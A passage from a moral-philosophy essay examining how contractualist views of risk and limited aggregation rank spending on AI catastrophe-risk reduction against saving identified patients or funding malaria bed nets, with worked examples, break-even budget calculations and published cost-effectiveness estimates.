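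Francis (2024) attacks the ex post view more directly in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. In his example, 99 million people must enter a lottery with 100 million tickets. Each gets one ticket, and anyone whose number comes up dies. We can stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger, but not both. There is a 99 per cent chance that somebody will die, so on the ex post view we should stop the lottery, just as we should if one man, Ted, held 99 million of the tickets.

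Suppose that Bill holds the only ticket in the lottery. We may surely prevent the broken fingers and let him run a one-in-100-million risk, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital although the trip slightly endangers pedestrians. Bill's ticket is exactly as dangerous to him when 99 million other people hold tickets. Francis argues that Bill's claim must therefore be exactly as strong as it was when he was alone, because what other people stand to lose cannot affect his own claim. The same is true of everyone else in the lottery, so nobody has the strong claim that the ex post view relies on.

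Otsuka's answer, as Francis presents it, is that the victim will be a real person, whoever it is. Francis replies that if the victim is going to be Bill, then Bill would also be the victim if he had entered the lottery alone with the same ticket. Either Bill has a strong claim in both lotteries, and we would have to let 99 million fingers break to spare him a tiny risk, or the strength of his claim depends on how many other people are in danger.

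If Francis is right, correlation should not affect the strength of a person's complaint about AI, since her prospects are the same whether or not the people around her share her fate. He thinks it would plainly be wrong to save one named man instead of 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers, so the New Yorkers' one-in-10,000 risks must count for something against a certain death. Those risks must count just as much if there is instead a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million will die together, and he would protect the New Yorkers even if a hundred named Texans died as a result. Someone who accepts only pairwise comparisons will deny that saving the named man is wrong. The argument is aimed at people who already accept limited aggregation, and its force depends on whether they may add up small risks of death.

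Curran accepts that correlation makes a moral difference. In her view, an average number of deaths matters only because we can usually infer from it what to expect, and so what we could say to the people we fail to help. We cannot do so when the average is 50 but the likely number is zero. Her position seems more reasonable for a single decision than for a general policy. Suppose 2,000 cities of a million people each lie near volcanoes, and each volcano independently has a 0.05 per cent chance of destroying its city. Protecting one city would almost certainly save nobody, and each ranked complaint in its favour concerns a 0.05 per cent risk. A policy of protecting all 2,000 has a 63 per cent chance of saving at least a million people, so the highest-ranked complaints are more than a thousand times as strong.

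Scanlon's contractualism tests principles rather than single acts, so its supporters could use this reasoning to defend ordinary precautions against rare disasters. The reasoning helps much less with human extinction, which can happen only once. Even for a policy against all the ways humanity could be destroyed, the strength of people's complaints would be limited by the combined probability of extinction.

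In a newer argument against equal treatment, Zameska compares the man facing the revolver with the box that may be empty. Endangering the man and destroying the box each have a one-in-six chance of killing someone. If we spare the box at the man's expense and it turns out to be empty, we have endangered him for nobody's sake, and we can't justify that to him. If we destroy the box and somebody was inside, we have at least chosen between two real people with equally strong reasons. Zameska accepts that critics will raise a harder version, in which the box has a one-in-six chance of holding 100 people, and replies that contractualists already face many problems of this kind because they refuse to add up complaints.

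Zameska also tentatively suggests that the ex post view should discount a complaint only by the chance that someone exists to make it. Everyone alive today certainly exists, so each of them would have a full-strength complaint against death by AI, however small the risk. But people who live under flight paths also certainly exist, so the same rule would give them full-strength complaints against every aeroplane.

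### Ordinary risks

Critics raised this kind of problem long before anyone applied these views to AI. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried, a law professor at Stanford, argues that the ex ante view "proves too little" and the ex post view "proves too much". If people know only their prospects, most will choose whatever principle does best on average, because that gives each person the best expected result. Contractualists then end up with roughly the policy they would get by adding up costs and benefits. If people instead know how things will turn out for them, almost any useful activity has a victim who would reject it. Hardly anyone would agree to certain death so that others could have a new bridge or avoid chickenpox.

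Discounting answers part of this objection. A single flight is very unlikely to kill anyone on the ground, so the complaints against it are tiny. But when a large enough population faces independent risks, at least one death is almost certain, so the complaint of whoever ends up worst off is barely discounted. For example, an activity that gives each of 100 million people a separate one-in-a-million chance of death will kill about 100 of them.

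The company's AI project, by contrast, raises everyone's chance of being killed from 4 per cent to 5 per cent, so each person's complaint concerns a one-in-100 risk on either view. On the ex ante view, this complaint is 10,000 times as strong as any complaint against the activity with scattered victims. On the ex post view, it is about one-hundredth as strong as the strongest complaint against that activity. A regulator who strictly followed the ex post view would therefore worry more about the activity that kills 100 people than about the project that might kill everyone. This seems to me the wrong priority, and few contractualists are likely to welcome it.

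Defenders of the ex post view can reply that a ban also has victims. Suikkanen notes that activities such as aviation save lives as well as end them, so people who would die without them have equally serious complaints against a ban. This reply works for ambulances and vaccines, but it is less convincing for activities that bring many people a modest benefit and occasionally kill someone.

### Suikkanen's synthesis

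Suikkanen tries to keep what is attractive in both views. Under his "risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism", people object to a principle once they know how it has turned out for them. They can object at full strength to the harm they suffered, and also to the risk they had to live under. In his example, a man plays Russian roulette on a stranger. If the gun does not fire, the stranger is unhurt but can still complain that the man put his life in danger. If it does fire, he can complain about both the danger and the death.

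Counting the harm in full handles cases like one that Reibetanz Moreau describes. A buried mine is certain to injure one of 100 labourers unless you go out in bad weather to remove it, which will give you pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. On the ex ante view, each labourer can complain only about a 1 per cent risk of injury, and that complaint is a tenth as strong as yours about the pneumonia, so you may stay in bed. Suikkanen can count the injured labourer's complaint in full, so it outweighs yours and you should go.

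The objection to risk is meant to handle Frick's vaccines, where the ordinary ex post view favours the paralysing one. A child given the paralysing vaccine can object both to her paralysis and to having faced a certainty of it, while a child who dies under the unreliable vaccine can object to her death and to having faced a 0.1 per cent risk of it. Suikkanen argues that if objections to risk are strong enough, the paralysed child has the stronger combined objection, and the government should choose the unreliable vaccine.

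He does not say how strong they must be, but Rüger's scores, on which a child loses 2 points from paralysis and 10 from death, allow a rough estimate. Suppose that an objection to a risk is worth w times the expected loss. The paralysed child's combined objection is then 2 + 2w, and the dead child's is 10 + 0.01w. The paralysed child's is stronger only if w is more than about 4. Living under a risk would then have to count over four times as much as an actual loss equal to the expected loss, which is a lot of weight to give a risk that left someone unharmed.

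Suikkanen says that some version of his view will match the right verdicts in such cases, whatever they are, because we can set the strength of objections to risk to fit them. He regards this as an advantage, since critics cannot reject the view for giving wrong verdicts. But we also cannot use the view to find the right verdicts until somebody settles the value of w on other grounds.

Unlike the ordinary ex post view, his proposal allows people to object to a company that exposes everyone to a 1 per cent chance of death even if nothing happens, as the stranger can object to the man with the revolver. But Suikkanen's examples mostly involve harms that are almost certain to happen to somebody, and he does not discount them. If we counted a possible death from AI at full strength, however unlikely, the problem of the migraine and the bystander would return.

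If we discount the complaint about living under the risk, the comparison with a dying patient does not change. Suppose an action lowers each person's chance of being killed by AI by Δq. Her complaint about the death is worth Δq × L, and her complaint about living under the risk adds w × Δq × L, for a total of (1 + w) × Δq × L. A patient who will die without treatment, and who stands to lose as much, has a complaint worth (1 + w) × L. The factor 1 + w cancels, so his complaint is 1/Δq times as strong as hers, as it was on the ex ante and ex post views.

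## When many small risk reductions may be counted together

Someone who only compares complaints one against one will always put a dying patient before a person whose risk of being killed by AI would fall a little. Under limited aggregation, eight billion of these smaller complaints could together outweigh the patient's, provided each is strong enough to count beside it. Whether they are strong enough depends on where we set the relevance threshold and on whether we discount a complaint for its probability before or after applying the threshold.

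### Claims that a person may press

Alex Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) gives the best-known account of the threshold, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. He restates and defends it in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). On this view, a person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

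Voorhoeve tests whether a claim is strong enough to count against a stronger one by imagining being the person who has it. This person cares about herself as much as morality permits and about a stranger only as much as morality requires. Her claim is relevant if she could then put it ahead of the stranger's. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend his own resources on curing himself instead of saving a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death, and enough cases of it outweigh one death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches outweighs a death.

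Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list. Sixty-four per cent agreed with both verdicts, and 31 per cent would save the one life in both cases. He warns that the sample was probably unrepresentative even of philosophers, because people interested in the topic were more likely to answer.

Seth Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* bases relevance on our duties of rescue. You can't claim a benefit at a stranger's expense if, given the choice, you would have had a duty to give it up for his sake. This argument doesn't depend on contractualism, which Lazar rejects.

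### Harry and the choking child

Voorhoeve's 2015 paper covers only decisions whose results are certain. Curran extends his idea to risk with her Sacrifice Test. Under this test, a complaint is relevant to a stronger one only if the person with the weaker complaint would be permitted to let the other person suffer the greater harm in order to avoid her own.

She applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue. On a walk, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a dangerous road with poor visibility. Nobody else is near, and the child will probably suffocate without help. Harry can see no traffic, but there is a very small chance that a car will appear and kill him as he crosses. Curran thinks it would be wrong not to cross. A complaint about a tiny risk of death therefore fails the test against a complaint about a large one, just as a complaint about a headache fails it against a complaint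 about death.

Curran mentions the objection that people may judge differently in a more abstract case, such as entering a lottery with a tiny chance of death to save someone. She gives more weight to everyday cases because moral theories are supposed to guide practice.

Harry would take on a new risk, whereas someone an AI safety programme passes over would miss a reduction in a risk she already has. Lazar thinks giving up a benefit is the right comparison. So suppose a woman owns a device that could either lower her own chance of being killed by AI by one in a billion or save a stranger who is about to die. One in a billion is the average American's risk of dying on the roads in about four and a half minutes, averaged over day and night. The woman plainly may not keep the device for herself. Her complaint is irrelevant, and so are those of the other eight billion people in her position,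 although together they amount to eight lives in expectation.

### How large a reduction would pass?

The table compares larger risk reductions with ordinary road risk and with the life expectancy of a 30-year-old who has 50 years left, assuming the catastrophe would otherwise happen immediately.

| Reduction in a person's risk of death | Her expected gain | Time in which an average American runs the same risk on the roads | Lives saved in expectation among eight billion people |
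|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.6 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 days | 10 months | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 days | 8.5 years | 8 million |
| 1 in 100 | 6 months | 85 years | 80 million |

At a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the complaint probably fails, because it is hard to excuse letting a child choke to avoid ten months' worth of road risk. Kidney donation doesn't show that a risk this small is enough of an excuse, even though most people regard giving a kidney to a stranger as generous, not obligatory. The donor faces a risk of death of roughly one to three in 10,000, but also goes through major surgery and loses an organ.

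British regulators let workers in dangerous jobs run a risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and reasonable people could disagree about whether someone must accept that risk to save a stranger. Few would blame a person who refused a 1-in-100 risk. The threshold at which a risk counts against someone else's near-certain death therefore probably lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, though only intuition supports these limits. Passing the Sacrifice Test may also not be enough to make a complaint relevant, because Curran presents the test as necessary for relevance, not sufficient.

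A sharp threshold has odd effects. If it were exactly 1 in 1,000, a programme that lowered everyone's risk by 1 in 1,001 would count for nothing against the patient, while a slightly better one would count for eight million lives. A programme that removed a 1-in-500 risk would also count for the 30-year-old but not for an 80-year-old, whose complaint is less than a fifth as strong. A defender could let complaints lose weight gradually as they approach the threshold, but would then have to say how quickly.

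### Discount first, or compare first?

Curran discounts each complaint by the probability of the harm and then asks whether the complaint is relevant. Somebody suggested to her that we could reverse the order. We would first compare the harms themselves, and since one death is as bad as another, every complaint about a risk of death would be relevant. We would then discount the complaints and add them up.

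She replies that this brings back the problem that discounting was meant to solve. In her example of a flight path over an island, comparing harms first would make the travellers' complaints about inconvenience irrelevant beside the islander's complaint about death, so nobody could ever justify opening the route.

This reply works if a complaint has a single strength for every purpose, which Francis denies. He thinks that whether a claim stays relevant beside a stronger rival depends on the worst harm the person might suffer, whatever its probability. But he thinks that whether it makes weaker claims irrelevant depends on the harm multiplied by its probability, as does the weight it adds to the total. The islander's tiny risk therefore cannot exclude the travellers' claims, and the planes may fly. But a one-in-a-billion risk of death remains relevant beside a patient's certain death. A gift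 that lowers everyone's risk by five in a billion, as in the earlier example, would count for 40 lives against the patient's one.

Curran thinks it may be disrespectful to weigh tiny risks against what a dying patient stands to lose. Francis thinks that protecting eight million New Yorkers from a one-in-10,000 risk, instead of saving 100 Texans, would not be disrespectful to the Texans even if it were wrong. His position is plausible here because the New Yorkers are at risk of the same harm as the Texans.

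Voorhoeve's reply to another objection gives some support to the same view. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who works on health policy, argues that relevance thresholds would make it wrong for public health systems to treat minor ailments. Voorhoeve answers that an untreated cold sometimes becomes a life-threatening lung infection. In a large population, we can be confident that some people will suffer serious harm this way, and their claims are relevant. However, his answer relies on that confidence, which we can't have about an unlikely catastrophe that would kill everyone or nobody.

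Francis illustrates a drawback of his view with a case in which we can either save one randomly chosen Californian from death or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. On his view, each Californian's risk is too small to make the migraines irrelevant, so with enough Texans we should prevent the migraines. Francis reports the philosopher Joe Horton's argument that it would be bizarre to save a named person from death rather than prevent any number of trivial harms, yet prevent the trivial harms when nobody knows who the victim is. Horton also thinks this combination undermines the intuition behind limited aggregation.

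Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment. He calculates that making the screens might cause between 100 and 330 deaths a year, based on the industry's share of the world economy and an estimate of 3.3 million annual deaths from air pollution. Few people think it obvious that we should stop making them. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if manufacture leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. This suggests that people distinguish small risks spread over many people from certain death for a few, although they may tolerate the pollution partly because nobody connects a particular death with a screen.

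Another problem comes from judging relevance by the worst harm a person might suffer. A football viewer has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying because the station interrupts the match. Her claim would then be relevant beside Jones's, and the total would include her whole expected loss, nearly all of which is missed football. With enough viewers, the total would outweigh Jones's claim and the station would keep the match on. Francis could avoid this by judging each possible harm separately and adding only the parts of her loss that come from serious ones. Lazar similarly assesses people's interests outcome by outcome. This change would not affect complaints about AI, since the harm at stake is death.

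### A patient or a child under a bed net

People who give to poor countries often lower many people's risks slightly instead of saving identified patients. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a bed net lowers a child's chance of dying by 1 in 500. Whether a complaint about AI is relevant depends on the strength of the competing complaint, and the child's is weaker than that of a patient facing certain death. If a complaint must be at least a thousandth as strong as the competing one to count, the AI complaint needs a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000 against the patient but only 1 in 500,000 against the child. A government programme that lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000 easily meets the second threshold. A gift that lowers it by five in a billion still fails, because the child's complaint is 400,000 times as strong.

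This helps AI safety only on the ex ante view. If a charity distributes 10,000 such nets, about 20 children would die without them, and at least one almost certainly would. On the ex post view, the worst-off child's complaint is therefore almost as strong as a patient's.

A government or donor that could buy nets could usually also save a patient, and on Voorhoeve's account the option of saving the patient can affect what it should do even when it should choose something else. Suppose a government can lower the AI risk by 1 in 10,000 for each of a billion citizens, or lower the risk of death by 1 in 100 for each of 10,000 heart patients. With a threshold of a thousandth, the AI complaints are relevant, so the government should choose the AI programme, which saves 100,000 lives in expectation, while treating the heart patients saves 100. Now suppose the government could also choose to save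 one man who will otherwise certainly die. The AI complaints are irrelevant beside his, but the heart patients' complaints are not, so the government should treat the heart patients.

Several critics have raised this objection using cases that involve deaths, paraplegia and severed fingers. The philosopher John Halstead adds that a follower of Voorhoeve should be willing to pay to find out whether the man can be saved, even though she knows she would not save him. Voorhoeve replies with a case in which you have a spare room but would rather live alone than take in an asylum seeker, as you are entitled to do. Then an old friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. Keeping the room empty would now break your promise, but you may offer it to the asylum seeker instead and explain to your friend why there is no space. If you are not sure whether your friend has asked, you should check,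 even though you know you would turn him down.

The reply shows that an option nobody takes can affect which other options are permissible. But it doesn't make the result about AI much easier to accept, because the dying man gains nothing when the government abandons the larger programme out of respect for him.

Lazar avoids some of these reversals by adding a rule. If a severed finger must give way to a life, and enough people's legs outweigh that life, then the finger must give way to the legs whether or not anyone can save the life. He admits that other reversals remain.

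Lazar also answers a problem that Patrick Tomlin raised in *On Limited Aggregation*. Suppose we can save one person's life, or spare someone else quadriplegia and many others a headache. Although headaches are irrelevant to a death, they seem able to decide a choice this close. Lazar says they can, because nobody has to put up with a headache just so that we prevent a death rather than quadriplegia. If this is right, a health measure that does almost as much good as its rival could be the better choice because it also lowers everyone's AI risk slightly, even by one in a billion. Kirsten Mann's *The relevance view* also defends limited aggregation against Tomlin's criticisms.

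### The same choice, many times

Refusing to add small risks together can leave everyone worse off when the same choice is repeated many times. Imagine a town of 100,000 people that faces 100,000 choices. Each time, it can either save a different named resident from losing a leg or remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for everyone. A person should accept that risk, about a month's worth of road risk, to save someone else's leg, so the small complaints are irrelevant and the town saves the leg. By the end, every resident has kept a leg but faced a 63 per cent chance of dying, and everyone would rather have lost the leg.

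Horton, Lazar and others have explored problems with the ex ante and ex post views. Lazar objects that the ex ante version of limited aggregation would save one man from a one-in-two risk of death rather than spare any number of people a one-in-10-million risk. Frick tries to avoid such results by letting total well-being sometimes outweigh complaints, but Lazar, drawing on Horton, argues that enough headaches could then outweigh a life.

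The ex post version has the opposite fault. It permits someone to impose a 1-in-100,000 risk of death on one person to spare many others a headache. But if a government makes the same choice for 100,000 people, it should expect one death, and the headaches become irrelevant. Lazar says that by this reasoning nobody could drive to the shop for popcorn. Defenders of the ex post version might reply that a series of permissible acts is itself permissible, but he finds this unconvincing.

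Lazar's solution starts from two hypothetical terrorist attacks, one on a subway station and one on an airport lounge. Each would kill 100 people on average, but the subway attack would expose more people to a lower risk each. He thinks you would have to accept the same danger to stop either, because your duty depends on how much risk you must bear to prevent a given expected number of deaths, not on how widely the risk of death is spread. He therefore compares each person's risk with the total that people on the other side stand to lose, provided that their losses are serious enough to be relevant.

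Lazar develops two versions of this hybrid view. In the first, a person keeps his claim unless he would have a duty to give up his own safety for the others. Lazar doesn't know whether someone would have to accept a one-in-two risk of death to prevent 10, 100 or 1,000 expected deaths, but he thinks some number must be high enough. In the second, a claim also loses its force whenever relevant interests on the other side outweigh it, even if its holder has no duty to give way. If ten million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, about ten of them can be expected to die, so on this version we should protect them before a man who faces a one-in-two risk, although he has no duty to sacrifice himself for them.

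The two versions can give different answers about AI. Suppose a donor can either make the gift that saves 40 lives in expectation or pay for an operation that saves one patient. If the patient has no duty to die so that 40 others may live, then under the first version the donor should save him. Now suppose 200,000 donors face this choice, and their gifts together would fund a programme that lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 1,000. The programme would save eight million lives in expectation, while the operations would save 200,000 patients. If each patient would have to give up his own rescue to prevent eight million deaths, nobody on either side has a claim, so the donors should fund the programme because it saves more lives in expectation. Each donor should then pay for an operation, even though together they should fund the programme. The second version avoids this conflict by favouring the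 programme whether the gifts are assessed singly or together.

Otsuka has suggested another way out, which Francis reports. People who reject aggregation might still support a government policy of saving the greater expected number, because the policy improves each person's prospects. If nobody yet knew who the 200,000 patients would be, and everyone were equally likely to be among them, each person would have a 1-in-40,000 chance of needing an operation. Each would prefer the programme because it lowers her risk 40 times as much. The argument doesn't work for patients who are already ill, or for people who are much more likely than others to become ill.

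### Which versions can count eight billion complaints

| Version of limited aggregation | When complaints about AI count | The gift, against one patient | The programme, against 200,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount first, as Curran does | When each person's reduction is large enough beside the strongest competing complaint | Save the patient | Unclear, because 1 in 1,000 is near the threshold |
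| Compare harms first, as Francis does | Whenever a serious enough harm is possible | Fund AI safety | Fund AI safety |
| Lazar's first hybrid | When the expected deaths are so many that a patient would have to give up his own rescue | Save the patient, probably | Fund AI safety, probably |
| Lazar's second hybrid | When the expected deaths outweigh the patients' deaths | Fund AI safety | Fund AI safety |

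If we discount first, the size of the population makes no difference until each person's reduction passes the threshold. For someone whose risk is 5 per cent, a measure would have to remove a fiftieth of that risk to lower it by 1 in 1,000, and a fifth to lower it by 1 in 100. A large government or a leading AI company might achieve that, but an ordinary donor could not. Curran would still object that even such a measure probably saves nobody, since the catastrophe probably won't happen. Switching to the ex post view doesn't make the threshold easier to reach, because a catastrophe that kills everyone gives each person the same complaint on both views.

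Francis's view and Lazar's second hybrid require only that the measure save more lives in expectation than its rival. If the rival would save a single patient, reducing each person's risk of death by more than one in eight billion is enough. Lazar's second hybrid still stops many people's missing a football match from outweighing Jones's agony, and Francis's view does so if it judges each possible harm separately. But neither protects a dying patient in this way when the people on the other side also risk death. A contractualist may find that too close to the adding up she set out to avoid, especially in Lazar's case, because he lets the total on one side decide whether a person on the other has a claim at all.

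## How the ranking against malaria aid depends on the sums involved

Most of the comparisons so far have set people at risk from AI against a patient who will die without treatment. A complaint about AI can more easily be stronger than a child's complaint about a missing bed net, but whether it is depends on how much money there is to spend. A bigger aid budget helps more people without doing more for each of them, while a bigger safety budget does more for each of the same eight billion people.

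### The same choice at three budgets

Suppose that a $5 net lowers its recipient's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000, and that both effects grow in proportion to the money spent. The assumed reduction from safety work is a tenth of the one used for the billion-dollar programme in the earlier examples. The table uses a world population of 8.2 billion.

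| Budget | People who get a net | Expected lives saved by nets | Each person's risk reduction from safety work | Expected lives saved by safety work | Strength of a safety complaint beside a net recipient's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 5 in 10 billion | 4.1 | One two-millionth |
| $1 billion | 200 million | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | One-tenth |
| $10 billion | 2 billion | 2 million | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | Equal |

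A donor who adds up expected lives will fund safety work in every row, because it saves 4.1 times as many lives whatever the budget. A donor who compares complaints one against one will buy nets with $5,000 or $1 billion, have no preference at $10 billion, and fund safety work with anything more. The choice changes because pairwise comparison ignores how many people a programme reaches, and extra money for nets only increases that number. Two donors who agree about every fact and about morality can therefore be right to support different causes because one of them is richer.

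### The break-even budget

Let r be the amount by which a net lowers its recipient's risk, a the amount by which each dollar of safety work lowers everyone's risk, and B the budget. The complaint of someone who goes without a net has strength r at every budget, and the complaint of someone who goes without the safety work has strength aB. They are equal at the break-even budget, B\*:

B\* = r / a

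In the example, a is one in 10 trillion per dollar, so B\* is $10 billion. If the strength of a complaint depends on years of life as well as risk, young children have the strongest complaints on both sides, so the answer changes little as long as the catastrophe would come soon.

The same quantities explain why the ranking by expected lives never changes. If a net costs c and N people are alive, nets save (B / c) × r lives and safety work saves B × a × N. Dividing the second by the first gives

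safety lives / net lives = aNc / r = Nc / B\*.

The budget cancels out. Nc, the cost of giving a net to every person alive, is $41 billion, and dividing that by $10 billion gives the 4.1 in the table. Safety work saves more lives than nets only if its break-even budget is below $41 billion. At exactly $41 billion, both programmes would reach everybody, so adding up people's complaints and comparing them one by one would have to give the same answer.

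Safety work can't reduce a person's risk by more than her total exposure. If that exposure is below r, the reduction in risk from a net, safety work will lose a pairwise comparison with nets at any budget. In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 that kills a tenth of humanity gives each person an exposure of about 1 in 1,000, and eliminating it completely would help that person no more than a $5 net.

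Returns to safety work also probably diminish. Jones uses a curve on which each extra dollar removes a constant share of whatever removable risk is left. If m is the part of a person's exposure that money can remove, and a is now the effect of the first dollar, then

risk reduction = m × (1 − e^(−aB/m)) and B\* = −(m / a) × ln(1 − r/m).

The break-even budget in the example rises from $10 billion to about $11 billion when m is 1 in 200, about $14 billion when m is 1 in 500, and about $26 billion when m is 1 in 900. It grows without limit as m falls towards 1 in 1,000.

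These results assume the ex ante view. On the ex post view, the strongest complaints in favour of nets are almost as strong as a dying patient's. The complaints in favour of safety work could be that strong only if it prevented a near-certain catastrophe, so a larger budget would not improve safety work's ranking.

Limited aggregation moves the turning point the other way. With the earlier threshold of a thousandth, the complaints about AI become relevant at $10 million. Once they are relevant, the ranking depends on the total complaints on each side, and in the example safety work has the larger total.

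Pairwise comparison also counts against nets, since someone who followed it strictly would not buy them while she could save a patient from certain death. Rethink Priorities avoids this by having contractualists maximise "the relevant strength-weighted moral claims that are addressed per dollar spent". Many net recipients can then outweigh one patient, provided that a claim to a 1-in-1,000 reduction in risk is strong enough to be relevant to his. But the $1 billion safety programme gives each person a claim a tenth as strong as a net recipient's, and it has 41 times as many claimants. A contractualist who prefers nets to both the patient and safety work at that budget would need a relevance threshold between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and a reason for putting it there.

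### What a net achieves

GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for 92 million mosquito nets, which will go to people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 through 2029. GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply, expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. It thinks 46 million of the nets would not otherwise reach anyone.

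If those extra nets account for all the prevented deaths, each costs the funders $6 and lowers one person's risk of death by about 1 in 690. If nobody can tell which families would have got a net anyway, the risk for each of the 92 million recipients falls by only about 1 in 1,400. The assumed figure of 1 in 1,000 lies between the two. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on people's happiness, has used older GiveWell estimates of $3 for each child covered and $2,941 for each life saved, which imply a reduction of about 1 in 980.

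The figures also agree at a larger scale. GiveWell has recommended over $1 billion for malaria programmes, including nets and preventive medicine for children, and expects the money to prevent over 200,000 deaths. The grant for the Congo covers only part of the cost of distributing the nets, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), so the full cost of preventing a death is somewhat above $4,100.

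An average over nets understates the strongest complaint, because malaria kills mostly young children and an adult in the same house gains much less from a net. GiveWell estimates that 8.4 per cent of Congolese children die before they are five and that malaria contributes to about 56 per cent of those deaths, so a newborn there has almost a 1-in-20 chance of dying before five with malaria as a contributing cause. If a net prevented a fifth of such deaths (an invented figure) during the two years it lasts, and the danger were the same in each of the first five years, the child's risk of death would fall by about 1 in 270. Pairwise comparison depends on the strongest individual complaint, so the break-even budget in the example would be about $38 billion instead of $10 billion.

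GiveWell's estimates depend on how well the nets work, how many children die of malaria in each area and how long the nets last. GiveWell investigated all three before making a $96 million grant for nets in four countries, but its report on the grant, *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025), still mentions "several unanswered research questions" that could change its calculations. An error of a factor of two would double or halve the break-even budget, which is small compared with the uncertainty on the AI side of the comparison.

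### What a safety dollar achieves

Rethink Priorities does not say how much its assumed risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 would cost. If that reduction is absolute, each living person would get a tenth of the benefit that a $5 net gives its recipient, a far smaller gap than the one between suffering electric shocks and missing a football match. Its case against safety work is much stronger for an ordinary donor, whose money would buy only a tiny part of that reduction.

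Shulman and Thornley list measures that the US government could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, such as wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They think it would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They argue that if we imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit our evidence about our own, the measures would prevent such a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points. These estimates are informed judgments, not based on any experiment or past record.

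Jones's baseline, which he assumed for the sake of the model, also implies a price for reducing the risk. Spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, would lower a 1 per cent risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, or 1 in 400 for each person. On his curve, the first billion dollars would lower it by about 1 in 8 million.

The table shows these figures beside the invented example. The fourth row uses a guess that the $10 billion for AI brings half of Shulman and Thornley's minimum reduction, because their 0.1 points covers the whole list. The break-even budgets assume that a net lowers risk by 1 in 1,000 and, except for Jones, that returns are proportional to spending.

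| Estimate for safety work | Spending | Reduction in each person's risk | Break-even budget | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $1,200 |
| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | $400 billion | 1 in 1,800 | $720 billion, more than the list costs | $88,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley, best guess | $400 billion | 1 in 360 | $144 billion | $18,000 |
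| AI part alone, if it brings half the minimum | $10 billion | 1 in 3,600 | $36 billion | $4,400 |
| Jones, baseline | $28 trillion | 1 in 400 | About $9 trillion | About $1 million at first |

On the published figures, nets do better by either method. Shulman and Thornley's best guess for the break-even budget is $144 billion, well over the $41 billion at which comparing expected lives would also favour nets, and a net prevents a death for a quarter of the price. Ranking safety work above nets requires believing that the best AI research is far more effective per dollar than these averages. That could be true, since Shulman and Thornley expect the best measures on their list to be more cost-effective than the rest, and in the fourth row's guess AI safety already costs about as much per life as nets.

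The two published prices differ by a factor of more than 50, and the example is about 800 times as favourable to safety work as Jones's baseline. A donor therefore cannot look up the effectiveness of AI safety work as she can that of nets, but she can use a break-even budget to work out what she would have to believe to prefer safety work. If she controls $1 billion and accepts only pairwise comparison, each dollar would have to lower everyone's risk ten times as much as in the example before she should prefer safety work to nets.

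### One gift, one programme or one principle

A $5,000 gift to a $10 billion AI safety fund lowers each person's risk by only 5 in 10 billion when judged alone, and the same money could have bought 1,000 malaria nets. The donor might instead justify her gift by the case for the whole fund. If every donor judged each gift alone, nobody would pay for anything that gives each person a tiny benefit, including work to prevent wars between great powers. So it matters whether a contractualist judges her gift, the fund or a principle that donors might share.

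Scanlon judges principles by asking what would happen if people generally accepted them. Salomon (2024), in *Maxim and Principle Contractualism*, thinks this test gives the wrong answer when other people do not do their part. He imagines a world in which charities would end poverty if everyone with money gave to them, but few people give, and the neglected charities spitefully do more harm than good with what they get. A principle of giving to poverty relief passes Scanlon's test there, so the test requires a lone donor to give money that will do more harm than good. Adding an exception for places where few people give does not help, because the poor could reasonably reject that version in favor of the simpler one, which would end their poverty if people generally accepted it.

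AI safety could pose the same problem even if nobody acted out of spite. Suppose AI safety research achieves nothing until it has $1 billion, and hardly anyone is contributing. A principle that everyone should contribute might pass Scanlon's test, but a donor who followed it would waste $5,000 that could have saved a child.

One remedy is to judge each act by itself, holding fixed what other people do. Salomon thinks this is too demanding. Someone with $20 to spare could never go to the cinema while a charity could use the money to feed somebody, since one film matters less than one meal. The burden becomes visible only over time, as she can never make plans of her own. He therefore proposes judging maxims, the policies a person might follow over time, while still holding fixed what everyone else does.

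Counting lifetime giving changes little for an ordinary donor. If she gives $5,000 a year to safety work for 40 years, her $200,000 lowers each person's risk by 2 in 100 million in the example, and the complaint of someone without a bed net is still 50,000 times as strong. For a foundation with $20 billion, the policy covers the whole sum, and in the example safety work ranks above nets. On Salomon's view, the ranking therefore still depends on wealth, but through what someone will give over a lifetime instead of the size of a single cheque.

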